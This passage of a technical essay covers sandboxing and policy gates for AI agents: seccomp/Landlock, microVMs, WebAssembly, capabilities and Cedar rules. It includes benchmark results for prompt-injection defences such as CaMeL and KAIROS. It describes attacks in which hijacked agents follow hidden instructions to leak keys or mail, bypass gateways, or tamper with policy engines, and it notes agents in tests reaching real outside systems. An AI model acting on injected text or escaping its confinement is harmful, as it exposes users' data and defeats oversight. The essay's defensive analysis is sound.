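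A core should have a theorem that covers the whole component, with its assumptions listed, and a build that checks every proof after every change. Gunton recommends a few such theorems because it is hard to work out what dozens of separate ones guarantee together. He also wants developers to state which versions of the code and the standard the proofs refer to. The SP1 project had published its translated circuits without saying which version of SP1 they came from.

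## How the edge is confined

A program that only does arithmetic in its own memory can't harm anyone. To read a file, contact a server or start another program, it has to make a system call to the operating system's kernel. A sandbox therefore has to control the program's system calls, its memory accesses, or both. It can do this with extra rules in the computer's own kernel, a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, a virtual machine, or checks that a compiler puts into the program.

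### Rules on system calls

Linux's seccomp mechanism runs a small filter on every system call and allows or refuses the call. The filter can read only the numbers that the program passes to the kernel. When a program opens a file, one of these numbers is the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read what is stored there. It can therefore stop a program from opening any files at all, but it can't let the program open an invoice while blocking access to a private key.

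A second mechanism, Landlock, fills this gap. It applies its rules after the kernel has worked out which file a name refers to, so a program can't get around them by using another name for the same file. It can also limit which network ports a program connects to.

Some decisions depend on information that exists only when a program makes a system call, such as which server it is trying to contact. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for AI agents that enforces fixed rules with seccomp and Landlock and sends the remaining decisions to a supervisor. The kernel pauses the program at the call until the supervisor responds.

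This makes a race possible. Suppose the invoice tool may contact only the company's mail server. A hijacked tool writes the mail server's address into its memory and asks to connect, and the supervisor reads the address and approves. If the kernel then read the address again, another thread of the tool could already have replaced it with the fraudster's address. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the address once, checks the copy and uses it to open the connection itself. The supervisor can't start a program on the tool's behalf in this way, so when the tool asks to start one, the supervisor freezes every thread and process that could change the arguments before it reads them.

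On a small workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the run time of a trivial command. Docker, which runs programs in containers, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. The Redis database handled 75,200 write requests per second inside Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the noise. A short network exchange took 55 microseconds when it went through the supervisor, instead of 20. The added delay is negligible for an agent that waits at least a tenth of a second for each answer from a language model.

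The weakness of this method is that the sandboxed program still calls the host's kernel directly. If one of the permitted system calls has an exploitable bug, an attacker may be able to take over the kernel and switch off all the rules. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock is not meant to protect against kernel flaws, side channels or deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. They also ran only ten checks of its effectiveness, such as trying to read a forbidden file. Sandlock passed them all, which shows that the rules work as configured but is little evidence of how they hold up against a skilled attacker. For hostile programs from many customers, Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine instead.

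### A substitute kernel

Google's gVisor is a second kernel that runs in user mode between the program and Linux. It handles the program's system calls itself and relies on Linux only for a smaller set of services. A malformed system call that would trigger a bug in Linux usually reaches gVisor's code instead. To take over the computer, an attacker would typically need a flaw in gVisor and another in the part of Linux that gVisor uses.

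gVisor slows every system call by intercepting it. It also has to imitate Linux, and Wang and Zheng note that build tools can depend on subtle details of how Linux behaves, so some run badly or not at all. They list gVisor's start-up time as about 200 milliseconds in their comparison, but they didn't measure it themselves.

### A small virtual machine

A program in a virtual machine has its own complete kernel. A hostile program that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine. Stage-two translation tables, which the Nitro engine also relies on, confine the virtual machine to its share of the physical memory. When it uses its virtual disk or network card, a program on the host called the virtual machine monitor carries out the request.

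A microVM is a virtual machine with a minimal kernel and few virtual devices, so that it starts quickly. Amazon runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs. Wang and Zheng put Firecracker's start-up time at about 100 milliseconds but did not measure it.

In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) built a microVM sandbox for AI coding agents on Apple computers. He argues that an agent inside it cannot reach the host's kernel and would have to break out through the monitor. This is slightly too strong as a general claim about microVMs, because on Linux the code that runs virtual machines, KVM, is part of the host's kernel. The agent still faces a much narrower interface than the hundreds of system calls Linux offers ordinary programs.

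A hijacked agent can still do harm in SideKernel without escaping the virtual machine. SideKernel shares the user's current folder with the virtual machine because a coding agent needs the code, so a hijacked agent can read, alter or delete everything in that folder. When the agent opens a network port inside the sandbox, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the host, so a malicious agent could offer the user a fake service.

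The user's credentials for the language model are better protected. They stay on the host, where a small proxy adds them to the agent's requests, so a hijacked agent can't steal them, although it can presumably still make requests with them through the proxy. Prasakis gives no measurements of SideKernel's start-up time or slowdown, and nobody has formally reviewed its security.

### Checks compiled into the program

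The last method, software fault isolation, doesn't need a separate process. The compiler adds a check before each memory access that could leave the sandbox, so a video player, for example, can run an untrusted decoder inside its own process. Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022) say in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* that entering such a sandbox has little more overhead than a function call.

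WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a simple instruction set designed for this purpose. Compilers can translate C, Rust, Python and many other languages into Wasm, and another compiler then turns the result into code for the processor. A Wasm program's memory addresses start at 0, and its memory size is always a multiple of 64 KiB (65,536 bytes).

Suppose the invoice tool has exactly 65,536 bytes, and one of its instructions reads 4 bytes starting 8 bytes after an address *a*. The read stays inside if

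*a* + 8 + 4 ≤ 65,536.

For *a* = 65,520, the left side is 65,532, and the program reads bytes 65,528 to 65,531. For *a* = 65,526, the left side is 65,538. The read would start inside the memory, at byte 65,534, but its last two bytes would lie outside, so the check stops the program.

The compiler has to do this sum in 64 bits. If *a* is 4,294,967,292, adding 8 in 32 bits gives 4, and the check would pass. If the code then used the full 64-bit sum as the address, it would read memory about four gigabytes past the start of the sandbox. This is the same mistake as in the first version of `charge`.

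Compilers have two common ways to avoid the comparison:

- **Masking** keeps only the lowest 16 bits of the address. An attempt to read from byte 65,540 then reads from byte 4. The program gets the wrong data, but from its own memory. (The sandbox needs a few spare bytes at the end, since a 4-byte read can start on the last byte.)
- **A guard region** leaves the check to the processor. The sandbox gets 4 GB of addresses as its memory, followed by another 4 GB that nobody may use. The highest address our instruction can compute is 8 bytes above the largest 32-bit number, which falls in the forbidden region, so the processor stops the program.

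Whether masking is faster than an explicit comparison depends on the processor, despite masking's reputation for speed. In tests on memory that could grow, Bosamiya and colleagues found the comparison three times as fast as masking on an AMD processor and only marginally slower on an Intel one.

The compiler also has to restrict where the program can jump, because otherwise the program could skip the checks. Even then, a sandboxed program can still corrupt its own data. For example, an overflow in the invoice tool's attachment reader could change an account number inside the sandbox.

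With this method, people have to trust the compiler. Compilers rearrange and remove instructions to make programs faster, and one wrongly removed check can let code escape the sandbox. Bosamiya and colleagues list such flaws in the Wasm compilers of Chrome and Safari, and in Lucet and Wasmtime, which run Wasm outside browsers. People also have to trust the runtime, the software that sets up the sandbox and handles the sandboxed code's requests for files and network connections.

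Bosamiya and colleagues' compiler, rWasm, requires less of this trust because it translates Wasm into Rust with Rust's unsafe features switched off. The Rust compiler then inserts the checks and removes those it can show are unnecessary. Converting an image with two sandboxed libraries took 30% longer than with ordinary compiled code.

### What the methods cost

| Method | Start-up | Slowdown | Trusted part |
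|---|---|---|---|
| seccomp and Landlock, with Sandlock | About 5 ms (Wang and Zheng, 2026) | None measurable for Redis; 35 µs more per supervised exchange (same source) | Linux kernel, about 26 million lines (Biggs and colleagues, 2018), plus Sandlock, about 7,000 (Wang and Zheng, 2026) |
| gVisor | About 200 ms, not their own measurement (Wang and Zheng, 2026) | Extra time on each system call, no figure | gVisor and the host's Linux kernel |
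| Firecracker | About 100 ms, not their own measurement (Wang and Zheng, 2026) | No figure | The monitor and the host's Linux kernel, including KVM |
| WebAssembly, with rWasm | No new process; entry costs little more than a function call (Bosamiya and colleagues, 2022) | 30% on an image conversion (same source) | The Rust compiler and the runtime |

These figures come from different machines and tasks, and the people who measured Sandlock and rWasm also built them. The figures are reliable enough to distinguish 5 milliseconds from 200, but I wouldn't use them to rank gVisor against Firecracker.

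The last column matters more for the split between core and edge. Most sandboxes in use rest on a large amount of unverified code, so putting the edge in a sandbox doesn't give a system a verified core. Suppose the invoice company runs a proved signing component on an ordinary Linux computer, next to the tool in its Sandlock sandbox. An attacker who takes over the tool and then exploits a bug in Linux can read the signing key from memory. The proof is still valid, but it depends on the kernel keeping other programs out of the component's memory, so the company's core includes all of Linux.

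The company can avoid this by running both parts on a verified kernel or hypervisor. It can also look for a sandbox with its own proof.

### Checking the compiled program

One way to get a verified sandbox is to check the compiler's output rather than verify the compiler. Native Client, an earlier Google sandbox for browsers, ran a program only if a checker had found all the necessary restrictions in its machine code. RockSalt, from 2012, is a checker of this kind with a machine-checked proof that the programs it accepts stay in the sandbox. Bosamiya and colleagues point out that both systems needed a special compiler to make the code easy to check. A checker doesn't slow down the programs it accepts, so any slowdown comes from the restrictions this compiler imposes.

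VeriWasm (2021) checks the output of an ordinary optimising Wasm compiler. It breaks isolation into simpler properties that it can check function by function, and its developers used the proof assistant Coq to verify the method. According to UCSD CNS's *Building a Safety Verifier for WASM* (2020), it checked about 10 functions a second. Two libraries from Firefox took less than 3 minutes each, and programs from the cloud company Fastly took a median of 6 minutes 30 seconds. This speed is acceptable for code that a customer uploads once and runs for months, but far too slow for a script that an agent has just written and needs to run immediately.

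Fastly used VeriWasm on its production platform, according to the *Research Statement* of Johnson, one of VeriWasm's developers. VeriWasm missed a flaw in Lucet and Wasmtime that let programs escape the sandbox. Bosamiya and colleagues trace this to VeriWasm's specification, which didn't properly distinguish signed from unsigned numbers. The `grant` function had a similar problem when −5 became 4,294,967,291. In a sandbox, the reverse conversion is dangerous, because compiled code that treats the address 4,294,967,291 as −5 reads from 5 bytes before the sandbox's memory.

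### Proving the compiler safe

vWasm (2022), also by Bosamiya and colleagues, is a compiler whose output never needs checking. Its theorem, simplified, says that

for every input program *p* and every number of steps *n*, compile(*p*) makes no access outside its sandbox in its first *n* steps,

provided that it starts in a valid state. The theorem doesn't require *p* to be correct or even well-intentioned. CompCert's theorem is different. It guarantees that the compiled program does what the source program says, but a C program that overflows its memory has no defined meaning to preserve.

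The proof groups each check with the memory access it protects. It shows that the program can enter a group only at its beginning, so nothing can jump past the check, and that no group makes a forbidden access. A run of any length is a series of these groups, so it makes no forbidden access.

Only the stage that inserts the checks needs a proof. Mistakes in the earlier stages, which read and optimise the Wasm program, can't endanger the host, because the verified stage makes their output safe. Random testing found more than 15 faults in vWasm that produced wrong results, but none of them threatened the sandbox. A developer could let an AI system write these earlier stages and still rely on the proof. People still have to trust the proof tools, the assembler, a model of the processor and the stage that prints the assembly code. The processor model and the printing stage total about 3,500 lines.

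vWasm took about two person-years to build, and its programs are slow. On a standard set of 30 tests, they took on average 3.5 to 7.5 times as long as those from other Wasm compilers. The proof is not to blame. Switching off the verified stage changed the running time by only 0.2%, so nearly all of the difference comes from the simple, unverified optimiser. rWasm took one person-month and produces much faster code, but its users have to trust the whole Rust compiler. For most companies today, I think rWasm is the better bargain.

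### Proving the runtime safe

Neither a checker nor a verified compiler covers what happens when a sandboxed program asks the runtime for a file. In *WaVe*, Johnson, Laufer and colleagues found a mistake in Wasmer, a widely used runtime. The function that deletes a folder checked that the folder belonged to the sandbox and stored the checked path, but then passed the original, unchecked path to the operating system. A sandboxed program could therefore delete folders elsewhere on the computer. Eight other functions in Wasmer performed the same check correctly.

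WaVe (2023) is a runtime with a proof that sandboxed code can't use the runtime's operating system calls to reach outside its sandbox. A verification tool called Prusti checks every place where the runtime calls the operating system. The runtime won't compile unless Prusti can show that each call touches only the sandbox's memory, the files in its assigned folder and the network addresses on its allowed list.

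For files, WaVe first replaces each symbolic link (a file that points to another location) with its target. It then follows the path, adding 1 to a count for each step into a folder and subtracting 1 for each `..`, which goes up one level. The path `inbox/../../keys` gives the counts 1, 0, −1 and 0. The final count is 0 even though `keys` lies outside the assigned folder, so WaVe requires that the count never fall below zero along the path.

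People have to trust 1,357 of WaVe's 7,264 lines, as well as Prusti itself. The security policy takes up 43 of those trusted lines, and the description of what each system call does takes up another 567. The proof is worth little if that description is wrong. Johnson and colleagues tested the description with random calls for 24 hours and found that WaVe left a file open when it shut down a sandbox. This fault, the only one they found, could eventually use up the number of files the host can have open, but it didn't break isolation.

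Verification did not make WaVe slower than Wasmtime, which is unverified. On average, five common file operations took 2.16 times as long in WaVe as they did through direct system calls, and 2.43 times as long in Wasmtime. In a database test with 811,000 calls, WaVe added 11% to the time the operating system took to handle the calls, while Wasmtime added 59%. Part of Wasmtime's extra time comes from features that WaVe lacks.

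WaVe assumes that the compiled program stays within its memory, which VeriWasm or vWasm could ensure. It also assumes that the assigned folder contains no special files, such as the Linux file that lets a process edit its own memory. Since the runtime and the sandbox share a process, a program that could open that file could rewrite the runtime.

Even a verified compiler and a verified runtime would depend on an operating system. Johnson describes unfinished proofs for Tock, a small operating system written in Rust. The work has already uncovered a flaw that let ordinary programs on some Arm processors read and write privileged memory. He also reports a proof for the part of Wasmtime's memory allocator that packs up to 16 times as many sandboxes into the same address space. Most of Wasmtime remains unverified, and he cites isolation flaws in it from 2023 and 2024. None of these sandbox proofs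 rules out timing leaks.

### What AI agents need from a sandbox

In 2026, AI agents in test environments reached real outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Prasakis cites this case to show how hard it is to contain capable agents. Ordinary coding agents also put unusual demands on a sandbox.

Wang and Zheng describe agents that install packages, run tests and fetch web pages dozens of times a minute. If an agent runs 40 commands a minute, each in a new sandbox, a start-up time of 5 milliseconds adds a total delay of a fifth of a second. At 300 milliseconds, their figure for Docker running without administrator rights, the delay is 12 seconds. SideKernel keeps the whole session in one microVM, so the user waits for it to start only once. However, the commands aren't isolated from each other, so a malicious script in the first one can tamper with all the rest.

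Agents also install packages, and installation often runs scripts written by strangers. The installer needs to use the network and write files, but the tests that follow may need neither, so no one fixed set of rules suits both. Sandlock can detect when the next program starts and withdraw network access from then on. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on program names for this, since hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or write its own. Sandlock can also hold back all file changes until someone decides to keep or discard them. SideKernel lets users save installed packages for later sessions, which is convenient but would also preserve any malicious ones.

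The hardest part of confinement is limiting network access to a few hosts. An agent needs to reach its language model, a package registry and perhaps some documentation. A rule that permits one internet address and port is too coarse, because an attacker may be able to receive data at the same address as a legitimate service. Sandlock can therefore restrict web requests by host, path and type, for example by allowing downloads from a registry but no uploads. Most web traffic is encrypted, though, and Sandlock's proxy can read it only if the sandboxed program accepts the proxy's certificate. SideKernel has only a switch that blocks all network access except to the Claude model's address. Choosing which hosts and actions to permit is a separate task, and even a flawless sandbox cannot prevent harm through those permitted by mistake.

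Many users of AI coding agents don't run them in a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 68 users, and only 26 (38%) did. Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it. The survey was small and informal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so Prasakis expects the true share of sandbox users to be lower. Those who had tried a sandbox complained most often about network settings and having to set up all their tools again.

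## What the edge is permitted to do

A mail program has to read the user's mail and send messages. Suppose it runs in a flawless sandbox that lets it reach the mailbox and the mail server but nothing else. An attacker who takes over the program with a crafted message can't touch the user's photos or tax records. But he can still send himself years of correspondence, delete the originals and write to the user's bank in the user's name. The sandbox is still working correctly, because a mail program is allowed to do all of these things.

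Isolation limits the damage from a takeover to what the program had permission to do. The possible damage therefore depends on how finely the system can divide permissions and how well the rules are written.

### Access lists and capabilities

Most operating systems store permissions with the object. Each file has a list of the users who may read or change it, and the kernel checks this list when a program tries to open the file by name. A capability system instead gives each program tokens for the objects it may use.

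An access list shows who can read a particular file, but finding everything one program can reach would require searching the lists of all the files on the machine. In a capability system, the capabilities a program holds are a complete list of what it can reach, which makes the program easier to confine.

In seL4, as Heiser describes it, each process has its own rights to individual objects, such as a page of memory or a channel to another process. Suppose one part of the invoice tool fetches an invoice and another part reads it. They can share a page of memory as follows:

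1. The first user process converts some of its free memory into a usable page. It gets a capability for this page with full rights.
2. It derives a weaker capability that only permits reading. A derived capability can have the same rights as the original or fewer, but never more.
3. It hands a writable capability to the fetching part and the read-only one to the reading part, which can now see the invoice but not alter it.
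4. When the work is done, it revokes the capabilities it handed out, and both parts lose access to the page.

Revocation doesn't erase copies that the reading part made in its own memory. Fine-grained rights also don't help much when the task is broad. For example, a program that searches all of the user's mail needs access to all of it.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described a compiler on a shared computer that kept usage statistics in a system folder. The compiler had permission to write to this folder, but ordinary users did not. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and let it overwrite the billing records.

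Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both the computer's operator and the user, and it used the operator's rights to carry out the user's request. A file name doesn't indicate whose rights should apply. If the compiler had required a capability for the output file instead of a name, the user could not have chosen the billing file, because he had no capability for it.

Heiser concludes that seL4 is not prone to confused deputy attacks, whereas all mainstream operating systems and all other verified kernels are vulnerable because they use access lists. This advantage is smaller for AI agents. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows injected instructions as a confused deputy that stays within the authority it was given. Such an agent may hold valid capabilities for both the mailbox and outgoing mail. A hostile message can cause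 it to use them together, and no check on either capability will detect anything wrong. The designer can prevent this by not giving both capabilities to the same component.

### Private data, hostile input and a way out

The programmer Simon Willison calls the most dangerous combination of permissions the "lethal trifecta". It consists of access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and the ability to communicate with the outside world.

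The usual data theft requires an agent that has private data, sees hostile content, and can send data out. If the agent can't send data out, a hostile message can still corrupt its results, but the attacker receives nothing. If it has no private data, there is nothing worth stealing. If it never sees hostile content, nobody is telling it to leak the data, unless its own code is hostile.

Wang and Zheng point out that a sandbox around one process can't break up this combination, because a legitimate task often needs all three. They suggest splitting the task into stages with different permissions. In their example, one program reads a private file and passes the text through a pipe to another program, which converts it to capital letters. The second program can't access the file, so an attacker who takes it over gets only what comes through the pipe.

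Wang and Zheng note that their sandbox limits what each stage may do but not what it writes into the pipe, so a hijacked stage can pass false data to the next one. They add that the sandbox can't check whether the designer has split the task sensibly.

### The invoice tool in stages

The invoice tool could use five stages. The language model is in the second, and the core is the fourth.

| Stage | Permissions | What an attacker could achieve by taking it over |
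|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Read the invoice mailbox on the company's mail server; save new invoices | Hide or alter invoices, or invent new ones |
| Read | See one invoice; output a supplier, an account number and an amount | Give false values for that invoice |
| Match | Compare these values with the company's purchase records; submit a payment order to the core | Submit false orders, which the core still checks |
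| Sign (core) | Use the signing key; read the payment rules and the list of approved accounts | Make any payment the bank will accept |
| Send | Receive signed orders; contact the bank | Delay, withhold or resend orders, but not change them |

The fetching stage comes closest to the dangerous combination, because it handles hostile mail, can read a mailbox and has a network connection. The company can reduce the risk by using a separate mailbox for invoices, giving this stage read-only access to it, and letting the stage connect only to the company's mail server. The stage doesn't need a language model, so an attacker couldn't control it by writing instructions in a message and would have to exploit a bug in its code.

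The reading stage does need a model. It should start afresh for each invoice, so that a hostile invoice can't influence the next. If the model runs on another company's computers, this stage also needs a connection to that company. Hempel and colleagues allow such a connection in their design, assuming that the model's provider isn't working with the attacker.

Bank orders need unique numbers, so that the bank can reject one that the sending stage submits twice.

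Wrong amounts are harder to stop. Suppose an approved supplier's invoice is for €950, but the reading stage outputs €9,500, either by mistake or because of a hidden instruction in the document. The account is on the approved list and the amount is below the company's limit, so the core signs. The money goes to the supplier, so a dishonest supplier gains from this but an outside fraudster doesn't. The matching stage can catch the error if there is a purchase record to compare with. An electricity bill usually has none, so the company could require a person to approve any bill that is much higher than the last one.

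### Keeping the decision outside the model

The company can divide the invoice tool in advance because its steps never change. A general assistant's steps depend on what the user asks and often on what it finds as it works. Several designs therefore let a language model propose actions while other software decides whether to carry them out.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "find the latest invoice, extract the amount, prepare a payment". The second reads the invoice but can't call any tools. Hostile text in the invoice can therefore change the amount but can't add a step that forwards the mailbox. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and checks the values against security policies before each tool call.

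Hempel and colleagues tested CaMeL, Progent, and their own system, KAIROS, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks. Progent restricts tool calls under a policy that a language model derives from the user's request. The agent in these tests ran on GPT-4.1.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
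| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| KAIROS, strict version | About the same as KAIROS | 42.7% |

CaMeL let through only one attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CaMeL, because its competitors ran the test, tried each configuration only once and provided no one to approve blocked actions. But CaMeL is also limited by its design, which fixes the program before the task begins, so Hempel and colleagues left it out of a second benchmark where agents work out the necessary steps as they go.

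KAIROS runs the agent in a microVM and checks everything that leaves it. Its policy lists trusted sources. KAIROS releases a message, for example, if the recipient's address came from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to see the data. The strict version refuses everything else. The normal version holds doubtful actions while the agent continues on a temporary copy of its files, and a second language model later decides whether to release those actions.

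The delay can provide useful evidence. In one of Hempel and colleagues' examples, an online guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts. When this one runs, it tries to send out the user's private key, and KAIROS discards it.

The strict version loses about half the tasks because legitimate work often looks like an attack. For example, a user may want the agent to write to an address it found in an email. The second model recovers these tasks, but an attacker can try to deceive it too. On another benchmark with a weaker agent, attacks adapted to KAIROS succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks where the user tells the agent to follow a document's instructions, such as paying a bill.

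### The Trinity design

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, propose a stricter separation that they call Trinity. The model can choose only from a fixed list of action types. A small program without any language model then computes a decision σ(*a*, *p*, *c*) from the action *a*, its parameters *p* and the context *c*, such as who is asking. Their theorem says that

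if σ(*a*, *p*, *c*) = deny, the system does not carry out the action, whatever the model outputs.

This holds if σ is implemented correctly and every tool call goes through it. The theorem follows almost directly from these conditions, so the difficult part is building a system that meets them, which is what a verified core is for.

Trinity also labels data as untrusted, internal or confidential, and blocks confidential data from going to less trusted recipients unless an audited step lifts the restriction. For example, hidden text in a PDF might lead the model to propose emailing the user's private key to an attacker, but the gate blocks the email because the key is labelled confidential. A third part of the design keeps untrusted documents away from the component that carries out actions and gives it only labelled summaries or extracted fields. A hijacked model could still put false information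 in those summaries.

Bhattarai and Vu set targets but report no test results. The targets include no forbidden actions, fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked, and a loss of less than 10% in task success. The strict version of KAIROS, which is a different design, lost far more than 10%.

Better training may not remove the need for these restrictions. Bhattarai and Vu argue that some hostile text will always have a chance of passing for an instruction, because a model receives its operator's instructions and an attacker's text in a single stream, with no unforgeable mark to show who wrote what. Their argument doesn't show that the chance is large, and people already rely on cryptographic keys that have a tiny probability of being guessed. But cryptographers can estimate how much work it takes to guess a key, while nobody has a comparable estimate for deceiving a language model.

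### Cedar

Amazon's open-source policy language Cedar has a formal model in Lean, and *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) lists it as formally verified. Amazon's customers have been able to use Cedar to control AI agents since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against the customer's Cedar rules.

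For the invoice company, two such rules might be:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"SubmitOrder", resource)
when { context.amount <= 10000 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"SubmitOrder", resource)
unless { context.accountApproved };
```

Cedar denies a request unless a rule permits it, and a `forbid` rule overrides any `permit` rule. An order therefore goes through only if it is for at most €10,000 and the account has approval. The sequence of the rules makes no difference.

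The source of each value matters. The amount comes from the model, so the rule can only keep it within bounds, but the approval has to come from a source the model can't influence, such as the core's own list. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction for an online shop, where a customer's status comes from a login token and the order size comes from the model.

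Because Cedar has no loops, software can translate its rules into logical formulas and analyse them. The analysis finds rules that permit everything or can never apply, and it shows the effect of a change. In one of AWS's examples, a shop gives bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. Someone then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new rule is longer and looks stricter, but it allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old rule denied.

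Cedar guarantees the same decision for the same request, but only for calls that reach the gateway. If the agent can write a script that opens its own network connection, the script bypasses the rules, so a sandbox has to block such connections. The gateway also needs protection from the agent. *AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs its policy engine and the agents within a single process trust boundary. An agent that took over that process could presumably tamper with the engine.

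AWS gives no test results for its gateway. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tested Cedar rules on recorded runs of agents working with medical records. The rules would have blocked all 99 runs in which an agent under attack tried to change a record, but also 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which an agent tried to change one. A rule against all changes would have blocked the same 99 runs and only six more of the ordinary ones.

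These figures don't show how many tasks Cedar would stop agents from completing in use. Two of the rules that blocked actions most often required the agent to name the patient and ask for confirmation before changing a record. A live agent could have done so after a refusal, but these agents' actions were recorded in advance. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard with rules written in Lean on live agents in settings such as retail. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. The zero is unsurprising because the guard and the count used the same rules. When the guard gave the agents feedback, their success at the tasks did not change significantly, which suggests that explaining a refusal can save much of the work that would otherwise be lost.

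### Who writes the rules

A verified engine enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. If the company types a limit of 100,000 instead of 10,000, Cedar's analysis won't flag the mistake, because both are sensible rules. The engine will follow the policy and permit a payment of €90,000.

A rule can also be correct for each action but miss the harm that several actions cause together. Five orders of €9,000 each comply with the €10,000 limit but add up to €45,000. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so other software has to supply the running total. *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, an Amazon text republished by HKU SPACE AI Hub, describes Dogwood, a newer language built on Cedar for rules about sequences of actions.

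Writing detailed rules by hand takes a lot of work. For the medical benchmark, other researchers had written a policy of 88 rules in ordinary language but programmed only 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues covered more of the policy by having a language model translate it into Cedar. They used Cedar's tools to check the result for invalid or contradictory rules, and a second model to judge whether it matched the original meaning. Amazon's service also translates plain language into Cedar. In both cases, a person still has to read the finished rules, just as someone has to read the theorem when an AI system writes a proof, but Cedar rules are short and fairly readable.

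Strict rules can prevent mistakes, but Mondl and colleagues found in field tests that overly narrow policies make agents so much less useful that developers switch the protection off. Asking a person about each doubtful case can also fail if there are too many cases. AWS warns that people tire of having to approve too many actions, though it gives no figures. A clerk who approves 200 requests a month, for example, is unlikely to notice one forged invoice among them.

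The company can ask for approval less often if the clerk approves suppliers' account numbers instead of individual payments. If it pays 200 invoices a month but adds only three suppliers, the clerk can check each supplier's account number carefully, for instance by telephone, and approve it once.

Approval should also permit no more than the person saw. In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a person's approval can't make up for a missing capability. When somebody approves the release of sensitive data, the approval works only once, and only for that data and recipient. In Zhang's own tests, the system allowed none of 119 unauthorised actions and refused none of 119 legitimate ones. These tests provide little evidence of how carefully people read approval prompts.

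Bhattarai and Vu take most seriously the objection that nobody will ever write a complete set of rules for a general-purpose assistant. They concede that no procedure can decide in general whether a sequence of actions is safe, but they argue that a gate only has to enforce the rules people have chosen. Every deployment restricts its agent somehow, they add, so the choice is between explicit restrictions and ones the model has to infer. They would start with conservative rules, add exceptions as needed and accept that the gate will sometimes block legitimate work.

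That reply is convincing for a bank payment, where a refused order wastes an hour and a wrong one may cost thousands of euros. It is weaker for an assistant whose users will switch off anything that gets in their way. In both cases, splitting the task into stages makes many of the rules very simple. For example, the rule "The stage that reads invoices has no network access" applies to every invoice and supplier, and nobody has to revise it when prices change.

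## Where to draw the boundary

The invoice company can choose where its core ends. It could move the matching stage, which compares invoices with purchase records, into the core. An attacker who took over the rest of the tool could then get a false order signed only if it matched a real purchase. But the core would have to read purchase records, and someone would have to specify and verify the code for that. The company could instead shrink the core to a tiny one that signs only orders a person has approved on a separate device, but the clerk would again have to approve 200 payments a month.

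Any boundary has four drawbacks: the core takes effort to verify, requests take time to cross the boundary, the interface can have flaws, and software outside the core can still do harm. A smaller core usually takes less effort to verify, but more requests cross its boundary and attackers can do more harm outside it.

### Verification effort

The seL4 team spent 11 person-years proving that 8,500 lines of C follow their specification, and the proof came to 200,000 lines. The often-quoted figure of 20 person-years includes 9 for tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Heiser's blog, adds that people wrote only 165,000 of the 200,000 lines and software generated the rest.

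The team's own account, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), gives these figures for the separate parts of the work:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proof that the C code follows the specification | 11 |
| Proof of integrity | 0.6 |
| Proof of confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Proof that the machine code follows the C code | 2 |

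The proof of functional correctness took five times as long as developing the kernel. The team estimated that it could build a new kernel and prove it correct in 8 person-years. A standard cost model predicts 4 person-years for a kernel of that size with no proof.

These figures don't scale in proportion to the core's size. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. The study covered 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems used to build larger proofs, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*. Since the effort of writing seL4's proofs grew in proportion to their length, the work of verifying a system should grow roughly with the square of the size of its specification.

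If a kernel has 10 operations and must preserve 10 conditions, its developers have to show that each operation preserves each condition, which makes 100 combinations. With 20 operations and 20 conditions, there are 400.

Suppose a specification of size *n* costs *n*² units of work. A core of size 10 then costs 100 units. If its designers can split it into five independent modules of size 2, each module costs 4 units and all five cost 20. Splitting usually makes the specification longer, though, because each module's interface needs a description. If the total grows by half, from 10 to 15, each module has size 3 and costs 9 units, so the five cost 45. In general, if *k* equal modules have a total specification *g* times as long as the original, they cost

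*k* × (*gn*/*k*)² = *g*²*n*²/*k*.

Splitting therefore saves work as long as *g*² is less than *k*. With five modules, the specification could grow to 2.2 times its original length before the saving disappeared. This calculation leaves out the proof that the modules work together correctly, which can be a large job.

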